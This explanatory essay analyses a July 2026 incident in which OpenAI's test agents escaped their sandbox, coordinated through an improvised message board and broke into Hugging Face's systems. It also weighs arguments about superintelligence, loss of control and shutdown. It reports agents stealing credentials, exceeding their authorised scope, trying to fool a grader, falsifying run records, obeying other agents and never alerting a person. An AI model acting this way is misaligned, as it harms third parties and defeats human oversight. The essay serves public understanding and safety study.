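# AI agents pursuing human-assigned goals: superintelligence, loss of control and the ability to stop them

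## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, so it can take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. In July 2026, the American company OpenAI was testing agents for hacking skill. While trying to do well on the test, the agents got out of their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Some commentators responded to the alarm that followed by saying that nobody should speak of superintelligence or lost control, because the agents were working on a task people had set and people could switch them off. Others held that an agent that takes access nobody gave it is dangerous whatever its task.

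Set out step by step, the sceptical reply is this:

1. The agent pursued a goal that people gave it.
2. People could still shut it down.
3. A superintelligence would set its own goals, and people could not shut it down.
4. So the agent was not a superintelligence.
5. People lose control of a system only when they can no longer stop it.
6. So people did not lose control.

Superintelligence here means an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive fields. Lines 4 and 6 are conclusions that rest on different sets of premises. Line 6 follows from 2 and 5 alone, regardless of whose goal the agent was pursuing. Line 4 requires 3 and either 1 or 2, because under premise 3 a superintelligence must have two features, and an agent that lacks either one does not qualify. So even if the agents strayed from their task, 4 still follows from 2 and 3. Premise 1 also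 supports 4 less strongly than it appears to. An agent can pursue the goal people gave it and still form further goals on the way, so getting from "people gave it a goal" to "it set none of its own" requires an extra assumption.

### Who asserts which premise

No commentator appears to have asserted all six lines of the argument in 2026. It combines claims from different people, not all of whom would accept the whole argument.

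The Indian Express came closest, in a September explainer that draws on Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists known for the view that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects depend on the institutions around it. By the newspaper's account, the two concede that companies neglected basic controls but do not conclude that AI is escaping human control. The agents were working on tasks that people had set, people were able to step in, and there is little sign that the agents had lasting goals of their own. These points cover lines 1, 2 and 6. The newspaper itself added a claim similar to premise 5, that anyone claiming a loss of control in the stronger sense should first show agents that follow their own goals, resist being stopped, or repeatedly get past their controls. The last of those conditions is much easier to meet than premise 5. Narayanan and Kapoor are also awkward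 sources to cite for line 6, because they use the phrase "loss of control" for these events themselves. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) even has it in the title. They probably mean a local failure of containment, which they think known methods would have prevented, rather than a general loss of human power over AI.

Premise 1 has the most supporters. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed leaky sandboxes (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). An editorial in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, described systems behaving just as people had designed them to. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into HuggingFace*, a commentator named Buckley compared the episode to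 sending a dog after a ball with the garden gate open. If the easiest ball to find is in the park, the dog goes there.

OpenAI has made statements that support each side. In July it said that its AI went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the same agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The two statements are compatible if "goal" means a high score in the first and the task together with its limits in the second. Whether premise 1 is true may then depend on how much of the instructions the word "goal" covers.

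The evidence for premise 2 is that OpenAI eventually shut down the testing environment and deactivated the model, as Raj reported in *Why OpenAI's rogue agent has the tech world worried*. But it acted late. The agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*.

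Premise 3 is the hardest to find anyone stating. Archer's essay *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), written with Nobel Suhendra, comes close. The essay argues that a truly general intelligence would step back from an absurd command and question it, so agents that carry on regardless have reached the limit of their generality. But that is a claim about general intelligence, and questioning a command falls short of choosing one's own goals. Senator Bernie Sanders has said that a superintelligent AI "could become independent of human control", in a video quoted in Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026). He was describing a possibility, whereas premise 3 makes this independence part of what a superintelligence is.

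Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and tests for it by asking whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. The July agents kept working on their tasks, a large share of which were impossible to complete as instructed. The essay argues that real agents would have questioned the tasks, or would have broken out simply to be free. A few instances did refuse to take part, citing ethical grounds, but the same models took part in other runs, and the essay attributes the refusals to statistical variation. It therefore accepts premise 1 and denies that the agents amounted to artificial general intelligence. It then warns of "super-intelligent instruments" acting strictly under human goals, which contradicts premise 3, and describes the July systems as running out of control, which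 contradicts premise 6.

As for line 4, hardly anyone in the dispute claims that the July agents were superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor had already called superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. If they are right, line 4 is true of every possible machine, so we learn nothing about the July agents from it.

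Some people openly dispute line 6. Hindustan Times reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said OpenAI "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure". He was clearly not using the standard in premise 5. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI was not using it either, since it speaks of loss of control when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

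### The counterargument

An agent that takes credentials, computing power or network access that nobody gave it has done something dangerous, whoever set its goal and whether or not it has an off switch. This can happen even when the goal is harmless, because a harmful step can help achieve it. An off switch protects people only if somebody notices the problem in time to use it, and the people harmed may not control the switch. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in OpenAI's test and no way to end it.

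Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* concedes that in some sense the AI was only doing what it was told, "but that's how misalignment was always going to work". Misalignment is the gap between what a system pursues and what people intended. The essay's model is the paperclip maximiser, an old thought experiment in which someone tells a vastly capable AI to make as many paperclips as possible and it converts the whole world into paperclips. Mouzouni (2026), in *The "Rogue AI" Fallacy*, also starts from premise 1 and reaches an alarming conclusion, that agents "obey too well" and the danger lies in instructions without bounds. James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist, asked in the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) what would happen if such a model tried to break into the power grid or tamper with financial systems.

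None of this requires the much stronger claim made by Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of the independent report on the incident. Antena 3's *Inteligența Artificială devine tot mai greu de controlat*, relaying the BBC, reports that she wrote that it looked like more than half of the way to a complete AI takeover. Someone who makes the counterargument can accept all six lines and still reject a seventh, which sceptics tend to add without stating it, that there is little to worry about if there is no superintelligence and no loss of control. LeCun does add it, and has "zero concerns" about the incidents. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, shared LeCun's diagnosis and blamed OpenAI's management for the hack, but concluded that companies must answer for such things, according to Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*.

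### What an agent is and what stops it

A language model is a program that computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the words in a huge body of text well. On its own, it only produces text.

To make an agent, engineers add a second program, often called a harness, which gives the model the goal and a record of what has happened so far. The model produces text that includes a command, such as to open a file or run some code. The harness carries out the command, adds the result to the record and passes the updated record back to the model. Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* describes the July system as a coding harness combined with a pre-release model that produced a plan for reaching "the provided goal". The loop may repeat thousands of times, and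 a developer can run hundreds of copies at once.

Agents are attractive because people can state the goal and the constraints and leave the means to the system. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out that this also creates the risk, because a user may find it difficult or impossible to specify every plan and sub-goal in advance. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes a "goal-plan-execution gap", in which the system can go wrong in turning the goal into a plan and again in turning the plan into actions. In July, the people set the test and the agents chose "their own targets and methods along the way", as Digital Trends' *OpenAI's powerful AI agents ran amok and hacked multiple services* put it.

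Much of an agent's persistence comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rates each attempt, and the developers' software adjusts the model's weights to make whatever led to high scores more likely. This can also strengthen unwanted behavior that happened to accompany success. For example, Astral Codex Ten reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 silently used a calculator tool to add one and one on about 5% of unrelated queries, apparently because training had somehow rewarded calculator use. Researchers use the term "specification gaming" for cases where a system meets the literal wording of a task, or scores well on it, in a way that the people who set the task did not want. People disagree about whether such training gives a model goals in any full sense. Daniel Hulme, who heads the AI safety company Conscium, told Live Science that models have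 no intent and that the intent belongs to the people who train them.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets developers compare models. ExploitGym, the benchmark in the July case, measures whether a model can exploit known software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI loosened the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, as Scientific American explained. Such a score is evidence of a system's capability, meaning what it can do, but doesn't measure its propensity, meaning how often it does something when it has the chance.

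Developers run such tests in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. In *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, Pueyo (2026) compares the sandbox to a locked exam room with a guard who will fetch books on request. The guard stands for software that downloads program packages from the internet for the agent. The walls are software too and can have flaws, so they may fail to contain an agent that is being tested for its skill at finding flaws.

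Shutting down an agent takes several steps because an agent has several parts. The weights are a file that stays on a disk whether or not anyone is using it. The agent is active only while certain processes run: one that computes the model's output on specialised chips, one that operates the harness, and others that carry out the agent's commands. Ending those processes stops the loop, but anything the agent has started elsewhere, such as a script on another company's server, keeps running, and a password it copied still works for any process that tries it. So the operator also has to revoke credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that give a program access to a system), cut network connections, and clean or rebuild the machines the agent reached. If several hundred copies were running, the operator has to find them all. An agent is stoppable, in the sense premise 2 requires, when people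 can notice what it is doing, halt all of it in time, and keep it halted.

### Capability, goals and stopping

How capable a system is, whose goal it pursues and who can stop it are separate questions, as older examples show. A chess engine beats any human at chess, pursues the goal its programmers set, and stops when someone closes the window. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, offers the Morris worm as a precedent. The worm had virtually no intelligence. Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student, wrote it to copy itself from computer to computer and released it in November 1988. Within a day it had infected about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time, and some institutions disconnected themselves for days. It had no goal beyond what Morris had put into it, and switching off the computer he started from would not have removed the copies.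 The paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment, has overwhelming capability and an assigned goal, and nobody can stop it.

In the six-line argument, premise 1 is about the goal, lines 2, 5 and 6 are about stopping the agents, and line 4 is about their capability. Only premise 3 connects line 4 to the rest. Anyone who relies on premise 3 judges how capable the agents were by who set their task and who controlled the off switch, without looking at what they could do. A commentator named Woodward told Scientific American that the agent stood out for its ability to combine several vulnerabilities and keep pursuing its objective, though it had not invented a wholly new method of hacking. This direct evidence supports line 4 better than premises 1 and 2 can, but hacking is only one of the many fields in which a superintelligence would have to excel.

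Premise 3 also rules out a superintelligence that people still control, which the builders of these systems say they want. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote in November 2026 that they would rather do without superintelligence than build one that takes away humanity's control over its own future (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They propose limiting how far such a system may surpass people, and loosening the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Their plan presupposes that people can control a superintelligence, which nobody has shown to be possible. But if premise 3 were true by definition of "superintelligence", Altman and Brockman would be contradicting themselves, and most readers of their proposal do not take it that way.

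## What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

Both sides of the dispute cite the same few days in July 2026, so the argument depends partly on what the agents did then and how well that is known. Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026): a 37-page technical report from OpenAI and a 91-page analysis from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. The longer account, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on the agents' messages to one another and on their chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Any claim about what the agents believed or wanted rests mostly on that text.

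### Impossible tasks

In each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, the agent is given a target program and a specific vulnerability in it. The agent has to use that vulnerability to break into the target and bring back a hidden string of characters, the flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without the internet. Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own network, downloaded packages for them, and agents in separate sandboxes shared it.

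Some of the vulnerabilities can't be exploited in the way the task requires. In one task, the program discarded the bug's output, so nobody could have used the bug to read the flag. The benchmark's developers didn't intend this, but it can be hard to tell whether a vulnerability is exploitable. According to Wijk and colleagues, the developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI instead counted the tasks that none of its models had ever answered correctly before the incident. There were 198 of these, or 22% of all tasks, and they made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

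These two figures seem inconsistent, since 30 per cent of 898 is about 270, well above 198. Either the developers' estimate is too high for the version OpenAI used, or OpenAI's models had returned correct flags for 70 or more tasks that nobody can solve as set. The second is possible because OpenAI's grading program checked only whether the flag was right, not how the agent had got it, although the agents did not know this.

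The agents also rarely gave up. OpenAI found that an agent could be more likely to take part in the unauthorised activity when its task was harder and when it was allowed to reason more. To find the upper limit of the models' skill, OpenAI had let some agents reason far more than its products allow, and many ran for several days.

### From the first notes to the break-in

The behavior started before July. On 8 May, during training, an agent was working on a spreadsheet task that needed files it could not reach. It tried to reach the internet through the Artifactory file store, failed, and happened to leave a file there. Four days later another agent, missing a different file, left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. More agents found these notes and added their own, creating a message board, and by 26 May some had also reached the internet through the store. In late June,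 agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory, and on 4 July their heavy use brought it down. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the message board. The leaders responsible for the response did not yet realize that the board had existed. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Late on 8 July, one of them, which called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, was stuck on the task whose bug had not led to a working exploit. It found a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt store and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. Some agents worked together on legitimate solutions, although the test's rules also prohibited that collaboration, but most of the traffic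 was about ways to cheat.

On 9 July an agent took over PHASEONE10841's notes and began handing out work. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget. While active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Nine of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random had received work that traced back to it. Agents shared tools, split jobs between them and set rules for putting an action on hold, and some ran experiments that risked ending their own runs. But the coordination was patchy. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause, and one announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. An agent that saw two waves of system resets predicted when the next would come and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but the wave did not arrive.

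The same day, agents took over an application that a customer was running on the machines of Modal, a cloud-computing company, but they did not compromise Modal's own platform. The application gave the agents easier access to the internet and later served as their base for the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents' interest in Hugging Face began on the morning of 9 July, when PHASEONE10841 came across a restricted dataset of another AI model's attempts at CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym, and asked the board for credentials. A day later an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them. Wijk and colleagues mention two working credentials, while OpenAI counts 14. For the rest of 10 July, agents mostly tried to open accounts and asked for access to private datasets, and some owners agreed.

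At about 04:40 UTC on 11 July, the agent that had posted the credentials found a flaw that made Hugging Face's servers give out private data, including credentials for the company's internal systems. After another agent confirmed the flaw, hundreds of agents dropped their other projects. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began joined the attack. That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server, and others spread from there into the rest of the company's systems. About 700 agents took part in total. At the peak, roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack.

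OpenAI reports that agents ran commands in 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and took full control of at least one machine. They also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained internal credentials and a limited amount of other data. They had administrator-level access across several groups of machines within 13 hours of first running a command on Hugging Face's servers. Some of the private data ended up in public repositories because agents used them to pass files to one another.

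The attack faded on 12 July, when many runs ended at once, including those of all the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why the runs ended. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Over the following days, agents also broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

### Which models took part

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The research model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, it had not been trained to comply with every request or built to demonstrate dangerous behavior. Both models ran with the test's loosened safeguards.

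This split doesn't show which model was more likely to attack, because it also depends on how many agents OpenAI launched with each model. The problem extended to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not an experimental model, though it played a smaller part. Its agents read the board, but one also repeated the break-in on a different Hugging Face server, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

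### The check that did not exist

Within an hour of PHASEONE10841's first message, an agent posted that it should be possible to work out the flag for any task from public information. Another agent later tested the idea on its own target and got a match. From then on, agents could have submitted correct flags, and OpenAI's grading program would have accepted them.

Most of these agents held back because of what they had read. After reaching the internet, some had found the ExploitGym paper, which counts a run as successful only if the agent returns the right flag and used the intended vulnerability to get it. The agents' instructions suggested the same requirements. The agents concluded that an AI model would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had found its flag another way. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag, because they expected the scorer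 to look for the first place the flag appeared. Some warned newcomers not to look at their own flags.

OpenAI had never built this second check. The agents could not easily find this out, because a run ended when the agent submitted its answer, so no agent could return to the board and report whether a computed flag had passed. Some agents tried to arrange for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had finished. They learned only the beginning of the command that started the scorer, which was not enough to correct the mistake. One agent that was close to submitting was less convinced that the check existed. It judged that the computed flag would probably be accepted and called off a riskier plan.

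The others had the answers and wanted to make them look legitimate. They tried to replace their target programs with easier ones, to interfere with the grading, and to falsify the records of their own runs, which about 7% of the agents studied managed to do on a small scale. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these efforts. Agents hoped to use records of earlier runs to find out how the scorer worked. A few thought part of the test might run on Hugging Face's machines, but they searched there for a connection and found none.

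OpenAI wrote in its summary of the incident that the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score". They broke into Hugging Face over a rule that nobody was enforcing. An agent that followed the rule on an impossible task was certain to fail, and many agents expected a check and so looked for ways to fool it.

### Why "stealing the answers" is incomplete

Early reports gave a simpler motive. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's technical report still describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions, but its shorter summary, published the same day, also explains the mistake about the grader.

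Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack between about 8 and 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July, when the most agents were joining. They had an AI model label the reasons that appeared in each agent's chain of thought, and an agent could have several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other runs | 89 |
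| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model also labeled each agent's main reason. For about 60% of agents, it was understanding the scorer or obtaining its code, and for about 30% it was finding solutions or records of other runs. So the motive given in the early reports was real, but probably not the most common. The two are hard to separate because the record of an earlier run might contain both a solution and clues about the scoring. The percentages are rough, since Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the labels carefully. Many agents had no definite plan. The agent that first ran commands on a Hugging Face server reasoned only that old logs might contain something new and that it had plenty of budget left to help others.

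A stronger reason to doubt the simple account doesn't depend on the labels. The agents could already compute their flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so an answer key would have given them little they didn't already have.

### How good the evidence is

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

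The evidence became much more complete between visits. At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators tried to trace messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them, most of those agents were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. For the last visit it supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, found with a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time the investigators took 100 messages at random, traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, and matched six more to an agent. They estimate that this set covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board, though agents also communicated in a few other places.

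OpenAI decided what the investigation would cover. The agreed period began on 26 June, although Fortune gives it as 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behavior, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. They also left out any attacks on other companies that were unrelated to the one against Hugging Face.

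OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text. It cut some details of how it had trained and used the research model, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the chains of thought, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state that, except where they say otherwise, the cuts removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their findings.

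A more serious weakness is that AI agents did most of the reading and analysis, because many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, far more than three people could read in six days. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models the investigators were studying. They left a large amount of data out of an early draft chart, and one made up differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which could make the attackers look better intentioned or better organised than they were. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

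This affects some findings more than others. The message count comes mainly from text searches, using rules that people and AI agents wrote together. The figure of 700 attackers depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts, and the account of motives depends on it even more. For the technical details of the break-in, Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out or verify its claims, and OpenAI drew partly on their work to write it. OpenAI did have outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, check its key findings. As of 9 September, the latest notice on the page where OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role was the 26 August announcement of its findings.

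The investigators could not test their explanations on the deactivated research model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers no longer had access to the model.

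## Whether the agents were pursuing the goal people gave them

Premise 1 is that the agent pursued a goal people gave it. People who agree on exactly what happened in July can still disagree about this premise, because "the goal people gave it" can mean at least four things.

| What "the assigned goal" can mean | What it was in the July test |
|---|---|
| The instruction as written | Break into the target program through one specified vulnerability and bring back the flag |
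| What the people who set the task intended | Show how well the model can exploit that vulnerability, working alone and inside the sandbox |
| The score the agent expected to be judged by | Pass a check on both the flag and the way the agent got it |
| The tendencies that training had rewarded | Keep going, work with other agents, look for ways around obstacles |

On most tasks, following the instruction, doing what the user wanted, earning a good score and behaving as training rewarded all lead to the same actions. When an agent fixes a bug in the way its user asked, for example, an observer can't tell which of these it was pursuing. They lead to different actions when a task is impossible as set, or when an agent can get the answer without doing the work. Many of the July tasks had both features.

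People chose the training that produced the tendencies in the last row, but they didn't assign those tendencies the way they assign a task. Some of those who say that humans gave the agents their goal seem to mean that humans chose the training.

### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation

OpenAI calls specification gaming "reward hacking" and illustrates it with a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. A more recent case comes from the training of the research model behind most of the July attack. An agent had to publish a post on a test social media site with a particular "updated" time, but the site had no way to set it. According to OpenAI, the agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. This satisfied the literal instruction,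 and the training process rewarded it.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it in new situations. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. The scoring rule was sound, since the developers did want the agent to get the coin. But nothing in training distinguished "get the coin" from "go right", so the mistake shows only when someone moves the coin.

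Specification gaming occurs when the wording of a goal, or the score used to measure it, doesn't match what people intended. Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the wording and the score are right, because the system has learned something other than what people intended.

The July agents fit the definition of specification gaming only loosely. A system that games a specification usually follows its literal wording, but these agents violated the wording of their instructions to satisfy a check that OpenAI had never built. OpenAI calls this kind of reasoning about how a test works "metagaming" and says the July attempt failed.

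Their cooperation looks more like misgeneralisation. OpenAI had trained its models to divide up work on a shared task through an official messaging tool. In July, agents with different tasks did something similar through folder names in a package store. OpenAI believes such improvised communication began as a generalisation from the official kind. However, it also found rare cases in which agents improvised channels during training and the training reinforced this.

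### What the agents knew

The agents did not follow their instructions, either as written or as intended. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions limited each agent to one vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI concluded that the agents "were not trying to do the task as OpenAI had intended".

Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to search between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that agents understood they were doing something unintended. They found strong evidence that agents often did, and no case in which an agent had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

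The sample is small, and the text a model writes while reasoning is an imperfect guide to what drives its behavior. A case at Anthropic, another AI company, offers some support from a different kind of evidence. According to Astral Codex Ten, the company's model Claude Mythos found the answer key to a test it was taking. Anthropic happened to be running a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and the output showed the model planning how to hide what it had done.

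A few of the July agents did act on their doubts. One worked out that another agent was probably uploading malicious datasets to Hugging Face and took no part in the attack. Another found that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to on ethical grounds, but it kept using credentials it had no right to. A third, which had access to email credentials through the application the agents had taken over at Modal, asked on the message board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the third agent complied. Judging by its name, the agent that vetoed the idea was the one that had found the flaw in Hugging Face's servers.

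None of the agents alerted a person. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered it. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, though the limits of the task seldom kept agents from joining in wrongdoing. Others saw no easy way to reach anyone and did not look for one.

### Assignments from other agents

Some agents were following goals that no person had set, because other agents had given them work. OpenAI lists four patterns of misalignment that it found: agents adopting one another's goals, reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks and unauthorised communication. It describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped, reasoning that "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF." Another agent then posted "GO" and gave it six minutes.

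Some agents gave up their own tasks to help others. This counts against one possible defence of premise 1, that the agents were all trying to pass the same test, so an agent that helped the group was still working towards the assigned goal. One agent promised to bring down its own target program so that others could learn whether a modified copy would replace it. If the experiment failed, the agent would almost certainly fail its task. It tried to put off the experiment for two hours, but another agent pressed it to keep its promise, and it appears to have gone ahead. In another case, an agent with a very large budget left agreed to end its run for the sake of an experiment after others urged it to. It reasoned that its own prospects might already be close to nothing.

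Many of these volunteers had already seen their flags and expected to fail because of them, so they thought they had little to lose. That doesn't explain why they wanted to help. Not every agent put the group first. The agent that had invented a way to send back information about the scorer removed its device minutes before submitting, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

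A researcher mentioned another possibility to Wijk and colleagues: OpenAI had trained its agents to cooperate in certain settings, so they may have mistaken messages on the board for instructions. If so, they were obeying a source that nobody had authorised. One agent noticed that they had drifted from the original task: "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary."

### The case against "rogue"

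People who object to the word "rogue" are right about a lot. The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He thinks the agent cheated, which is different from running amok. Oli Buckley, also a cybersecurity professor, said in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* that the models had not developed an agenda of their own. People had built a test that measured success by results, relaxed the security controls, and underestimated how the model might succeed. Newport adds that developers build these systems to get around network restrictions and break into servers.

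Later evidence supports them on motive. The agents worked hard to deceive an automated grader, but OpenAI found little sign that they tried to deceive human reviewers, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak examples. No transcript is known to show an agent pursuing a project unconnected with the test. Agents that volunteer to ruin their own runs also don't fit the science-fiction picture of a machine that escapes to pursue its own ends.

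The critics' other argument is about the companies' responsibility. Homeland Security Newswire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem*, an essay by a scholar of technology law, argues that only humans go rogue and that calling software rogue makes it seem as if the companies could have done little. It says computer scientists have known for decades that software with a fixed objective and no stated limits will try every option. Newport makes a similar complaint about OpenAI, citing a Financial Times report that the company had been warned its methods could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident".

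Stating limits seems to help keep agents within them. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. It compared the brief, general instructions it uses in research with the set-up of its coding product Codex, which includes instructions to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, the Codex set-up could cut the rate of break-ins to less than 1% of the rate under the research set-up. OpenAI changed the harness as well as the instructions, so the instructions may not explain the whole reduction.

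Still, the July agents had a stated limit. Buckley compares them to a dog that runs through an open gate after a ball, but his comparison omits the limit because nobody has told the dog which ball to fetch. Newport describes the specified vulnerability as a suggestion, but it was a requirement in OpenAI's test. Newport, Woodward and Buckley were all speaking in July, a month before the detailed reports, and could not have known how often the agents had acknowledged the limit.

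Newport also attributes the plan to the unpredictability of language models. ExploitGym had reported that agents often broke in through a vulnerability other than the one provided, which he takes as a sign of quirkiness. But OpenAI found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing became more common during training. We would expect that if training rewarded the habit, but random quirks would have no reason to become more common. Newport himself writes that such plans are "often misaligned with our intentions", which is most of what people on the other side argue.

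Part of the disagreement is only about what "rogue" means. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the agent was "definitely rogue" because its behavior went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but said he did not mean that it had malicious goals of its own. He rejected the claim that it had simply done as it was told, since hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task. Samuel Hammond, whom Astral Codex Ten cites, reserves the word for an AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. By that standard, the July agents were misbehaving rather than rogue.

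People can stop calling the agents "rogue" without playing down what they did. In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides important issues, then describes an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute that was in one respect worse than the July one. An agent there invented several human identities and used them to persuade a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The July agents had vetoed a much milder form of social engineering, but their restraint is weak evidence of what other agents will do.

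### Agency as the power to originate ends

The essay in Social Europe bases the objection to "rogue" on the view that a real agent sets its own ends and can refuse a task. One could object that people remain agents even when they carry out absurd or harmful orders. The essay replies that agency depends on being able to refuse. A person who obeys such an order has to overcome judgement, values or at least discomfort, which is why others hold that person responsible. The essay argues that the July agents had nothing to overcome, because they had no ends that an assigned goal could conflict with. As for the sacrifices, it notes that such systems routinely start and end copies of themselves, that developers had trained these models to help one another, and that the word "sacrifice" only reflects the human-sounding language they learned.

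The refusals are a harder problem for the essay's argument. The essay attributes them to statistical variation, which may be correct, but this explanation weakens the test. If variation between runs is enough to discount a refusal, only a model that refused every time could pass, and a sceptic could then say that its developers had trained it to refuse. No behavior would count as evidence of agency, and people's conclusions would depend on what they already believed about such systems. The claim that the agents had nothing to overcome is also hard to reconcile with the transcripts in which an agent raises an ethical objection and then sets it aside. It is unclear whether those passages reflect a real conflict or only resemble one.

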